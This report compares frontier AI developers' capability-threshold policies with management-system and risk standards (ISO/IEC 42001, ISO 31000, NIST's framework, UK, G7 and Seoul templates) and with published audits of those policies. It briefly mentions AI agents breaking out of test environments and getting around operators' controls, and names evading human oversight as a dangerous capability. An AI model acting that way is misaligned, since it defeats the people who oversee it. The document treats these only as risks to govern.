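| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Finds out why a test was late |

Threshold policies most often lack what clauses 9 and 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 cover. Suppose the invented developer's internal auditor finds that the spring biology test took place seven weeks late. Besides running the missed test, the developer must look for the cause, decide whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, make a change and check that it worked. The cause might be that only one employee could book the laboratory, and the remedy might be to train another. At the management review, top management then considers the audit results and any changes outside the company, and decides what to alter.

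An auditor can find a late test this way only if the company has committed to a testing date. Google DeepMind's published framework does not commit the company to a testing interval, so an auditor there could not use it to find a late test. An audit checks a company against the standard and the company's own rules, so vague rules are easy to satisfy. A developer that wants its internal audit to find problems should write down its thresholds and testing intervals first.

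The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical adoption of the ISO text, defines risk in much the same broad way as ISO 31000, which lets a company concentrate on risks to itself. But Clause 6 also requires a separate AI system impact assessment, which covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. Hyperproof, a compliance software company, calls this pairing of risk and impact assessments unique to the standard. The impact assessment goes some way towards making the company consider people outside it, though the company still decides how much weight to give their interests.

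### Controls and the statement of applicability

In standards, a control is a measure that changes a risk. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 reference controls under nine objectives, according to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*. They cover policies, roles, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for outsiders, responsible use, and suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing them.

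The organisation first decides which controls it needs to treat its risks, then checks them against Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing. It may add controls of its own. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which gives its reason for applying or excluding each Annex A control. An organisation that buys all its AI from others, for example, might exclude the controls on preparing training data. Management must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any remaining risk.

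In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, StackAware, which uses ChatGPT in its business, relied on OpenAI's indemnity to transfer some of the risk of copyright lawsuits. It reduced the risk of leaking sensitive information by turning off training on its data, accepted a marginal remaining risk, and applied every Annex A control. Those choices seem sensible for a company whose worst outcomes are a leak or a lawsuit. A frontier developer can use the same options, but an indemnity cannot transfer the harm of a pandemic away from the people who fall ill.

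No heading in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions dangerous capabilities or the protection of model weights. The hypothetical developer would need to write controls for both, perhaps drawing on ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, for the weights.

A NIST table that matches its own subcategories with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 points to another weakness. For Manage 1.1, the decision on whether to proceed with a system, NIST lists only items from the annex and none from clauses 4 to 10. A company can exclude annex controls if it gives reasons. An auditor would probably question a developer that excluded testing before release, but someone judging a developer's certificate should still ask to see the statement of applicability, which the standard does not require the company to publish.

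### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000 is an advisory standard with three parts: principles, a framework for building risk management into an organisation, and a cycle of steps from setting criteria to review. ISO/IEC 23894, also advisory, has the same structure and adds material specific to AI, including typical sources of risk and how the process fits the stages of a system's life.

ISO/IEC 42001 can be used with these. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, it avoids specific guidance on management processes, and an organisation can combine other standards, accepted frameworks and its own experience. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires the invented developer to have a risk assessment method that gives consistent results, and ISO/IEC 23894 can help it choose one. NIST takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, and its definitions of risk tolerance and residual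 risk from ISO Guide 73, ISO's vocabulary of risk terms. A company can therefore use NIST's framework and the ISO standards together with the same definitions of these terms.

### One risk under two tolerances

Suppose the hypothetical developer wants to release its new model. It estimates that, without safeguards, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses the model to cause an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 10 deaths a year. Its safeguards cut the likelihood by 90 per cent, to 1 in 10,000, which leaves a residual risk of 1 expected death a year. The developer tolerates up to 5 expected deaths a year, so it accepts the risk and releases the model.

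A hypothetical rival with an identical model, the same estimates and the same safeguards, but a tolerance of 0.1, would have to reject the risk. To release the model, it would need safeguards that cut the likelihood by 99 per cent, which would lower the expected toll to exactly 0.1.

Either developer could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An auditor would check that each had set criteria, assessed the risk consistently, justified its controls and had management accept the remaining risk. The standard does not set a tolerance, so the auditor has no ground for preferring 0.1 to 5. The more lenient developer could even weaken its safeguards until they only halved the likelihood, leaving 5 expected deaths a year, and still conform. If the stricter developer released its model with a residual risk of 1, it would break its own rule and might lose its certificate. Certification thus gives a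 company some reason to choose a tolerance it can easily meet.

The estimates are also much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. There is no record of such outbreaks to support the figure of 1 in 1,000, and a score of 60 on a biology test does not convert into a yearly likelihood. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the residual risk would be 10, twice the lenient developer's tolerance. An error of that size would be unsurprising for an event that has never happened. The risk criteria should therefore specify in advance whether to use the best guess or a cautious upper estimate, because a developer that decides afterwards can choose whichever one permits the release.

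Developers should also specify whether the limit covers each model or all their models together. If the lenient developer applies its tolerance of 5 to each model, it can release six models with a residual risk of 1 each, for a total of 6. NIST defines residual risk in Manage 1.4 as the sum of all unmitigated risks, which favours adding up the risks across models.

The developer could limit rare catastrophes separately by adding a rule, for example that no event killing more than 1,000 people may have a yearly likelihood above 1 in a million. Under this rule, which is also invented, both developers in the example would have to reject the model, because 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times too likely. The form of the criteria can therefore matter as much as the number.

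### How certification works and who holds a certificate

A company that wants a certificate first defines the scope of its management system, meaning the parts of the organisation and the activities it covers. It then hires a certification body, ideally one accredited by a national authority that assesses such bodies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies.

The audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In stage two, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The company must resolve any major failure before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year. The hypothetical developer finishes a model every six months, so it could release two models between audits.

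According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, if the management system covers only part of an organisation, "top management" means the people who run that part. A company could therefore certify one product division without the company's chief executive ever taking part in a management review.

Amazon's cloud division announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. The certificate concerns how Amazon runs the service and does not necessarily cover how each developer trained its model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate for its AI management system. Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Policy, but the certificate does not validate the thresholds in it. An auditor can check whether Anthropic follows its own procedures, but does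 not decide how much biological knowledge makes a model dangerous.

### Objections and replies

Critics of management systems object mainly that the organisation sets its own risk tolerance. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". That definition suits a company risking its own money, but when a frontier developer releases a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the company collects the revenue and other people bear most of the risk.

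NIST replies that law, regulation and sector guidelines can supply the risk tolerance, and that organisations should define a reasonable one only where no such guidelines exist. Aviation supports this, since its limit on catastrophic failures works partly because regulators impose it on every manufacturer. But no regulator has set a similar number for frontier AI, so for now the company's own figure is usually the only one. Threshold policies have the same weakness because developers choose their own thresholds, but developers at least publish them, whereas a company can keep its risk criteria private and still pass an audit.

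The other reply is NIST's provision for stopping when risk is unacceptable. It applies when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or catastrophic risks are "present". In these cases, work "should cease in a safe manner". The provision is broader than Google DeepMind's conditions because it applies to development as well as release.

The passage's force depends on what it means for a catastrophic risk to be "present". The lenient hypothetical developer has a residual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year of causing 10,000 deaths. Read literally, the passage says this developer should stop because a catastrophic risk is present, even though its own tolerance allows the release. On a looser reading, the risk is present only if it is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, so work can continue. The literal reading fits the grammar better, but applied strictly it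 would stop almost any model with some small chance of contributing to a disaster. NIST gives no likelihood at which the passage takes effect. The passage also appears in the framework's introductory part and not in its 72 subcategories, so staff working only through the subcategories would miss it. A drafter who wants to rely on it should copy it into the policy and add a likelihood.

Defenders of certification reasonably argue that outsiders can check a company's process over time, even though a certificate gives no assurance about any particular model. A company that keeps records, runs internal audits and fixes the causes of problems is more likely to catch its mistakes than one that got a single model right by luck and may well get the next one wrong. NIST makes no strong claim about the effects of its own framework. It said in 2023 that measuring whether the framework makes AI systems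 more trustworthy would be part of its future work, and it acknowledged that using the framework would not by itself give an organisation the right incentives.

The age of the documents also matters. NIST's framework came out two months before GPT-4. ISO/IEC 42001 came out nine months after GPT-4, but its introduction still focuses on automated decisions, data analysis and systems that keep learning during use. NIST's Map 1.1 also starts with a system's intended purposes, which fits general-purpose models poorly.

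A process can still handle dangers that nobody considered when writing it. Under Measure 3.1, organisations regularly look for unanticipated risks, and under Manage 2.3 they have procedures for responding to a previously unknown one. If a developer's staff noticed agents breaking out of a test environment, they would have somewhere to report it and someone would be obliged to respond, even if no threshold mentioned escape. But staff look for the risks they know about, and neither document describes what a dangerous frontier model looks like. A management system for frontier AI therefore needs threat models from elsewhere, and developers' threshold policies are an obvious source.

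### Revisions since 2025

According to a notice above the framework's *Executive Summary*, NIST is revising its 2023 framework partly because the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The first candidate for removal is Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity. These deletions would not change the text on risk tolerance, on deciding whether to proceed, or on stopping, though a wider revision could. A policy that cites the framework should give the version and date, so that a later edition does not change the company's commitments without the company deciding to.

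In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The profile is for infrastructure operators, so it will affect frontier developers mainly through their customers' demands. ISO/IEC 42001 remains in its first edition, but it is now also a European standard, and the Slovenian version came out in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026). Being a European standard does not by itself make certification a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

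NIST's most relevant new guidance for frontier developers is separate from the framework. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls, a danger missing from the twelve risks NIST listed in 2024. Among other things, they call for developers to shut down the unwanted behaviour, confirm that it is contained before the agents resume work, and notify the government.

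## Why the first government templates asked for thresholds

In October 2023, the UK government could have referred AI developers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, then nine months old, for managing severe risks. It instead published its own paper, whose main idea was thresholds set in advance. Thresholds also appear in the commitments that AI companies signed at Seoul in May 2024 and in guidance that NIST itself drafted that July. A company that cites these documents as precedent for a threshold policy assumes that governments preferred thresholds to management systems. The record only partly supports that assumption, and governments gave few reasons for their choices.

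### The UK paper of October 2023

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out on 27 October 2023, five days before the summit at Bletchley Park. It describes nine processes that a developer's safety policy might include. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", has seven practices:

1. Assess risks thoroughly before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring afterwards.
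2. Set "risk thresholds" in advance that limit how much risk is acceptable.
3. Commit in advance to specific extra safeguards at each threshold, then assess the residual risk.
4. Fit the safeguards to each stage, from training and internal use to public release and publishing the weights.
5. Prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards.
6. Share details of the risk assessment and the safeguards with government authorities and other AI companies.
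7. Commit to internal accountability and outside verification, for example through independent audits.

Thresholds, safeguards agreed in advance and preparations to pause make up an if-then commitment. Most of the other practices would fit in a management system.

The sentence in the summary that best explains the UK government's focus says that policies must be "proportionate and based on capabilities which are the key driver of risk". It begins with a warning against stifling innovation, so it is mainly about limiting the burden of such policies. The government offered no evidence there that capabilities drive risk more than other factors do, and its own advice on stages of release points to another factor. It noted that some models are dangerous merely to possess because someone might steal them, while others pose a significant risk only after a large-scale or irreversible release.

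To set a "risk threshold", a company would start with an outcome to avoid, such as releasing a system that significantly raises the risk of cyber-attacks or fraud. It would then link that outcome to dangerous capabilities and to specific test results, precisely enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached the threshold. The invented developer's rule, a score of 70 after a 10-point allowance, would meet that standard, but OpenAI's "holistic judgment" probably would not. The government acknowledged that no fixed set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, so companies could also consider expert forecasts and unexpected observations. It also recommended lower "buffer" thresholds, which serve the same purpose as alert lines.

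Several of the details come from conventional risk management. After adding safeguards, the company assesses the residual risk and may apply risk acceptance criteria, such as requiring that the risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". The board might approve the policy, and named individuals might answer for key decisions. The UK government wanted companies to separate roles within risk management so that staff could check each other's work. It also suggested that companies tell the authorities when a model reaches a threshold and again before release.

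The UK government's announcement on the same day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, put it more narrowly, describing policies in which companies would say "at what level of dangerous capabilities" they would slow or pause their work. Someone who read only the announcement would have expected a capability threshold, but the paper describes a limit on risk that companies apply partly by testing capabilities. The paper also describes itself as a potential menu for a very small number of organisations, not government policy, so "template" slightly overstates its status.

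### The G7 code of the same week

Three days later, on 30 October, the G7, which includes the UK and the United States, issued a voluntary code with no capability thresholds (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023).

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for developers. They should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, including weapons, cyber-attacks, models that copy themselves, bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. They should publish their governance and risk management policies, update them regularly, and train staff in their duties. They should also help to develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate.

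The G7 code says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Nobody could apply that consistently, because the G7 did not specify how large a risk must be to count as substantial. NIST's provision for stopping when catastrophic risks are "present" has the same defect.

The G7 code and the UK paper had a common source, the commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023. Inflection AI, an AI developer, says in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on those commitments, and six of the nine processes in the UK paper come from them. The main difference is that the UK government added capability scaling and placed it first.

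### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official page for the promises that companies made on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially, and others had joined by February 2025. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

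Five of the paragraphs cover the outcome on managing risk. In them, companies promise to assess risks across the lifecycle and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They must explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one, and they must keep improving their methods. A company that cannot keep the risk below its threshold promises not to develop or deploy the model. The outcome on accountability requires companies to assign roles and enough resources, and the outcome on transparency requires them to explain how outsiders take part.

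A footnote lets companies define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, provided that someone can assess whether a model has breached it. The invented developer could therefore publish its tolerance of 5 expected deaths a year instead of its biology score. Its estimates are so uncertain that it is doubtful anyone could assess a breach of that limit, but the footnote's wording doesn't rule out such a threshold.

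Ministers were more specific about capabilities the next day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* describes an agreement by 27 nations and the European Union to develop shared risk thresholds, which includes agreeing when model capabilities could pose severe risks. They named two such capabilities: helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in early 2025. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert workshop at that summit, still lists measurement, coordination and the response to a crossed threshold as open questions.

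The Effective Altruism Forum post summarizes the Seoul text as a promise to write responsible scaling policies, and notes that it doesn't settle where the thresholds sit or whether the safeguards are good enough. The companies kept control of both decisions, which are the hardest parts of a threshold policy to write.

### NIST's drafts on misuse

In July 2024, NIST's US AI Safety Institute released its own draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It covers large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health. The institute said it was building on the AI Risk Management Framework and described its aims using the framework's four functions.

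Under the first NIST draft, a developer lists "threat profiles", each of which names an attacker, the harmful task and the capabilities that would help. The developer estimates the impact if the attacker succeeded, then sets a risk threshold for each profile. This is the ordinary risk process applied to a narrow set of dangers. The draft also advises developers to weigh benefits when setting thresholds, and to revise the thresholds when factors such as expected benefits change. A company could use that advice to justify raising a threshold just as a model starts to look valuable, which is what if-then commitments are meant to prevent.

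The institute rewrote this step in the second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Developers now match the capabilities they anticipate to the safeguards those capabilities require. This is much closer to an if-then commitment, though the step itself sets no specific capability level. Most of the risk process remained. Developers still estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, consider their risk tolerance, and assess the residual risk before release. They may leave a safety margin, which should be larger for more severe or less certain risks.

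The second draft is firmest on theft. It says a developer whose model is safe only while its weights stay secret should build the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk grows.

The institute also wrote that "misuse risk is not simply a function of model capabilities", because attackers may need equipment, materials and a way to distribute a weapon. That is hard to reconcile with the British claim that capabilities are the key driver. The claim is easier to defend if it means only that capabilities change faster than the other parts of the risk and that developers can test them.

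NIST has not finalized the guidance, as far as the published record shows. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, and *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still described it as a draft in a March 2026 update.

### Five explanations

Two of the five usual explanations for the interest in thresholds rest on statements the UK government made at the time. The other three are inferred from well-documented circumstances.

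| Explanation | Status | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies already had policies to copy | Documented for the UK | The government said it had collected existing and proposed practices | That the Seoul text came from the same policies |
| Governments wanted to burden only the most capable models | Documented | The UK paper gives this as a reason for focusing on capabilities | That this favoured thresholds over a management system |
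| Nobody could estimate the probabilities | Inferred | NIST acknowledged the difficulty | That the difficulty decided the form of any template |
| Summit dates left no time for standards bodies | Inferred | The dates | That more time would have changed the choice |
| The new safety institutes were there to test models | Inferred | The purpose of the UK institute | That this purpose shaped the template |

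There is strong evidence that the first government templates copied company practice. In its announcement, the UK government described capability scaling as something several companies "are already putting into action". The technology secretary had asked leading companies for their policies in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its first one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a response to a NIST request for comments, says that the testing organisation now called METR helped Anthropic write that policy and published the general idea a few days later. Officials therefore had an existing policy to work from and a name for the approach.

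"Several" overstated the number, however, since OpenAI did not publish its framework until December. The government also influenced the companies. DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection published documents on responsible capability scaling before the summit, after the government had asked companies about it. Officials also added many elements of their own, including the notices to government and the risk acceptance criteria. The signatories at Seoul were the companies themselves, and they were unlikely to sign anything far from what they already did or planned, though this is undocumented.

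The wish to spare smaller developers is equally well documented, but it does more to explain which companies the UK government addressed than what it asked of them. A government could require a full management system from only a handful of frontier developers, and the G7 did something similar with its code for organisations building the most advanced systems. Thresholds do have the extra advantage, as Karnofsky pointed out, of placing little burden on a frontier developer until its models become dangerous.

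Counting parameters, or weights, would not have singled out the risky models. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters. They thought that few, if any, posed serious risks. A government that wants to burden only dangerous models needs some test of capability.

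Thresholds are attractive because probabilities are hard to estimate, as the invented developer's case shows. By its own estimate, its residual risk was well within its tolerance, but if the true likelihood were ten times higher, the risk would be twice the tolerance. The calculation therefore cannot settle whether to release the model. Under the threshold rule, the developer knows immediately that the stated safeguards must be in place, because the adjusted score has reached 70.

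But somebody still had to choose 70, and a good argument for 70 over 60 or 80 would need an estimate of how much likelier an outbreak becomes at each score. A threshold therefore moves the guess about probability to an earlier stage, where fewer people notice it. Participants in the OECD workshop raised this difficulty of translating between capability and risk. They also said that aviation's numerical limit is hard to imitate because frontier models keep changing, have little incident history and can be used for almost any purpose. Some objected that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds.

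The history of NIST's drafts doesn't fit this explanation neatly. In the first draft, NIST asked for risk thresholds even though it admitted that isolated tests rarely show how likely or severe a real harm would be. Schuett and colleagues then advised NIST that developers should not decide on release by comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds, and that the guidance should allow for capability thresholds. The second draft moved in that direction. In its announcement of that draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST credited feedback from more than 70 experts but did not list this change among its key updates. The advice from Schuett and colleagues may have been decisive, but the published record doesn't show that it was.

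Lack of time looks like the weakest of the five explanations. Officials did work to deadlines. The UK paper followed the request to companies by about a month, and the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) notes that NIST's first draft appeared on the 270th day after a presidential order on AI. A standards body, which works by consensus, could not have written anything new for frontier models that quickly. But ISO 31000 and NIST's framework already existed, and the G7 wrote a management-style code in time for the same summit. ISO/IEC 42001 had been out for five months by the time of the Seoul summit, where companies promised to take international standards into account but did not name any.

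It is more plausible that safety institutes favoured thresholds because they were built to test models, though nobody has documented this. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, the day before the paper came out, and the UK government said the institute would test new types of AI to learn what each model could do. Such an institute can check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It would also need information about attackers to check a company's estimate of risk, and access to staff and records to audit a management system. However, the UK government had asked companies for their policies before it announced the institute, and the American institute built its first draft around risk thresholds, which model tests alone could not show a model had reached.

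### Why NIST's framework was not the template

In the United States, the first version of AI 800-1 started partly from NIST's general framework. NIST published it in July 2024, on the same day as its generative AI profile. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, complained about the two documents' different audiences, saying that AI 800-1 concentrated on the companies that first develop a model, while the profile covered the entire lifecycle and so included the companies that adapt and deploy models. NIST evidently thought that dangerous capabilities needed guidance separate from its general framework.

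The UK government gave no reason for not starting from NIST's framework. Neither the introduction to its paper nor the chapter on capability scaling mentions the framework, though the introduction says the paper should complement work at the OECD, the G7 and standards bodies. The most likely reason is that officials wanted to know in advance when a developer would slow down or stop, and a company can follow the framework closely without ever specifying this. The framework is also meant for organisations of every kind, whereas the British paper was for a few developers.

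The two approaches were compatible. When the Federation of American Scientists proposed criteria for a good threshold policy, it took one directly from NIST, that the developer should state the likelihood and severity of harm it is prepared to accept. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had done so publicly. The federation still thought their policies were better than none, but warned that such voluntary promises could make government action seem less urgent.

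### How far governments favoured thresholds

Governments preferred thresholds set in advance for one purpose, deciding when a developer must add safeguards or stop. The British paper and the Seoul commitments both include such thresholds, and the G7 code is weaker without them. Beyond that, the preference was weak. All these documents were voluntary, and the British and Seoul texts refer to risk thresholds or intolerable risk, with capabilities as one way to define them. NIST began with risk and moved towards capabilities only in its second draft. Officials borrowed freely from risk management for roles, resources, monitoring and outside checks.

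Companies adopted the two halves unequally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' policies and found that every developer fell below 25 per cent on defining risk tolerances. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The exact figures depend on the study's marking scheme and matter less than where the gaps are. The UK government had suggested risk acceptance criteria and wanted assessments that tried to cover all plausible and consequential risks. Companies mostly wrote about weapons, cyber-attacks and a few other named dangers, and described the acceptable level of risk with words like "severe".

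*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) recommends basing thresholds on several measures, including capabilities and estimates of the probability and severity of harm. It also calls for thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, partly because a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below its own threshold. The early templates encouraged outside verification but gave governments no power to enforce anything. A drafter can fairly cite the UK paper or the Seoul commitments in support of thresholds, but a policy with capability thresholds and no risk criteria, residual risk assessment or audit omits much of what the UK government suggested in 2023.

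## Auditing a threshold policy against risk management standards

An auditor can go through the steps of the ISO 31000 risk process in order and check what a company's threshold policy commits it to do at each step. This produces a list of gaps but no certificate, because ISO 31000 only offers guidance. Two groups of researchers have published audits of this kind.

In a 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC Guide 51, and in places with ISO 14971, the medical device risk standard. They did not score the frameworks, whereas *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve against 65 weighted criteria. The latter study comes from SaferAI, a group that wants AI companies to adopt risk management practices from industries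 such as aviation and nuclear power. Three SaferAI staff also worked on the memo. Both audits cover only public documents, so they can't show whether a company does more or less than it publishes.

### Criteria, and the comparison with aviation

Under ISO/IEC 23894, companies that set risk criteria should consider how they will define and measure likelihood and consequences, and how they will account for several risks together. An auditor therefore looks for a limit on risk and the reasons behind it. Frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies seldom explain why they set a threshold at a particular level. Anthropic was among the most explicit, but it offered only a loose analogy with biosafety levels. The analogy explains the form of the levels but not how much risk Anthropic accepts at each. Readers also cannot tell whether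 fourth-level thresholds for weapons and for AI research represent similar amounts of danger.

Aviation has a criterion of the kind the standards describe. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The rule specifies an event, a unit of exposure and a maximum frequency. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is one of the clearer ones in AI, but it doesn't specify how often OpenAI would expect an attack, with or without safeguards.

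Engineers check aviation's limit by calculating an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, because crashes are too rare to count. At the permitted rate of one per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one crash from such a failure in about 333 years. The engineers use fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, and event trees, which follow a fault forward to its consequences. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft is lost only when both fail in the same hour, the combined rate is one in 10 billion, which is within the limit.

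Calculating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts doesn't work for frontier AI. There are no reliable failure rates for parts such as a model's refusals or a company's filters. The parts also don't fail independently, because an attacker who gets past the refusals can reuse the method, share it, and then attack the filters. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as one reason why developers can't simply copy aviation's risk management, which deals mostly with accidents and much less with deliberate misuse.

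Other industries have criteria that allow for more uncertainty. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Between those figures, the decision doesn't depend on the number alone. A pair of limits like this would suit AI better than a single threshold, since the risk estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

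A risk criterion combines severity and likelihood, and the companies have so far published at most the severity. xAI wants to avoid more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure, and OpenAI also defines severe harm by its scale. Stelling and colleagues found no company that expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none that described how it had chosen a tolerance.

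### Finding risks that nobody has listed

At this step the standards give a procedure for finding risks, not a list of them. Under ISO 31000, a company should consider the sources of risk, the events they might lead to, who would be harmed, and how reliable its own knowledge is. The five frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues read mostly begin with a fixed set of dangers and say little about the limits of the company's knowledge. Some describe their process as "holistic" without explaining what that means.

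None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored above 10 per cent for committing to look for new kinds of risk. Meta did better, though, on identifying new dangers after release, because it describes periodic threat-modelling exercises and workshops with outside experts. Companies often cite red-teaming as a way to find new risks, but they also use the term for testing safeguards. A red team told to get weapons advice past a filter will probably not report other kinds of danger. An auditor should ask what instructions the team had and which risk it last found that was not already in the policy.

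A known danger can also arise in a new way. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that can read very long inputs. Such a model may help with a biological weapon using knowledge from documents the user supplies, even if it learned little dangerous biology in training. The invented developer's 100 questions, put to the model without any documents, would give an accurate score but miss this danger, because the developer's threat model would be out of date.

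### From test results to estimates of risk

An auditor should pick one test result and trace it through the company's documents to a statement about likelihood and severity. In most frameworks, the documents stop short of such a statement. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rely heavily on model evaluations, rarely explain how a result translates into risk, and often leave out how they combine results from several methods. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 recommend using several complementary techniques when events are very uncertain, and ISO 31000 also recommends considering how well existing safeguards work.

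ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has a useful rule for companies that test one model and infer the safety of another. A manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences between the devices could affect hazards. Meta and Anthropic both compare new models with earlier or similar ones to decide how much testing to do, but their frameworks don't make clear whether they examine the differences in this way. If a developer skipped the laboratory trial for a smaller version of its new model, an auditor would want to know whether the smaller version could search the web or run code when the larger one could not.

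Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10 per cent or less for numerical indicators of danger. None of the twelve set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round them succeeding. Only Anthropic got full marks for testing frequency, because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power between tests. Seven companies scored 10 per cent or less on this, although any alert threshold depends on how often models are tested.

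### Decisions, safeguards and oversight

Threshold policies do better at setting out how companies act on results. Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Meta, for instance, ties its risk levels to stopping development, withholding release or releasing. Most frameworks, though not Microsoft's, leave out the Guide 51 step of judging risk both before and after adding safeguards. The first judgement determines which safeguards a model needs, and the second determines whether they were enough for release.

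An auditor checks that the company has explained why it chose its safeguards and how it plans to put them in place. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks tend to list safeguards without such a plan. Guide 51 says a maker should design the danger out where possible, then add guards, and rely on information for users last. For an AI model, that might put removing dangerous material from the training data ahead of filters, and filters ahead of rules that customers promise to follow. Safeguards against models that escape human control were the weakest area, with a median mark of 6 per cent. Stelling and colleagues say that companies mostly describe research they hope to do, which may be honest given how little anyone knows, but gives an auditor nothing to inspect.

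The gap with other industries looks least excusable in oversight, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic documented a senior officer with responsibility for its policy. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 per cent for having a board committee that can review decisions. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside testers report.

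The standards treat review as part of the process, so an auditor should also compare successive versions of a policy. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration in AI research, and named three councils that might review decisions. Version 3.0 dropped the number and replaced the councils with an "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises. Companies can have good reasons for such changes, but unless they explain them, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitments. Anthropic did publish its reasons when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026.

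### What an audit against the standards would miss

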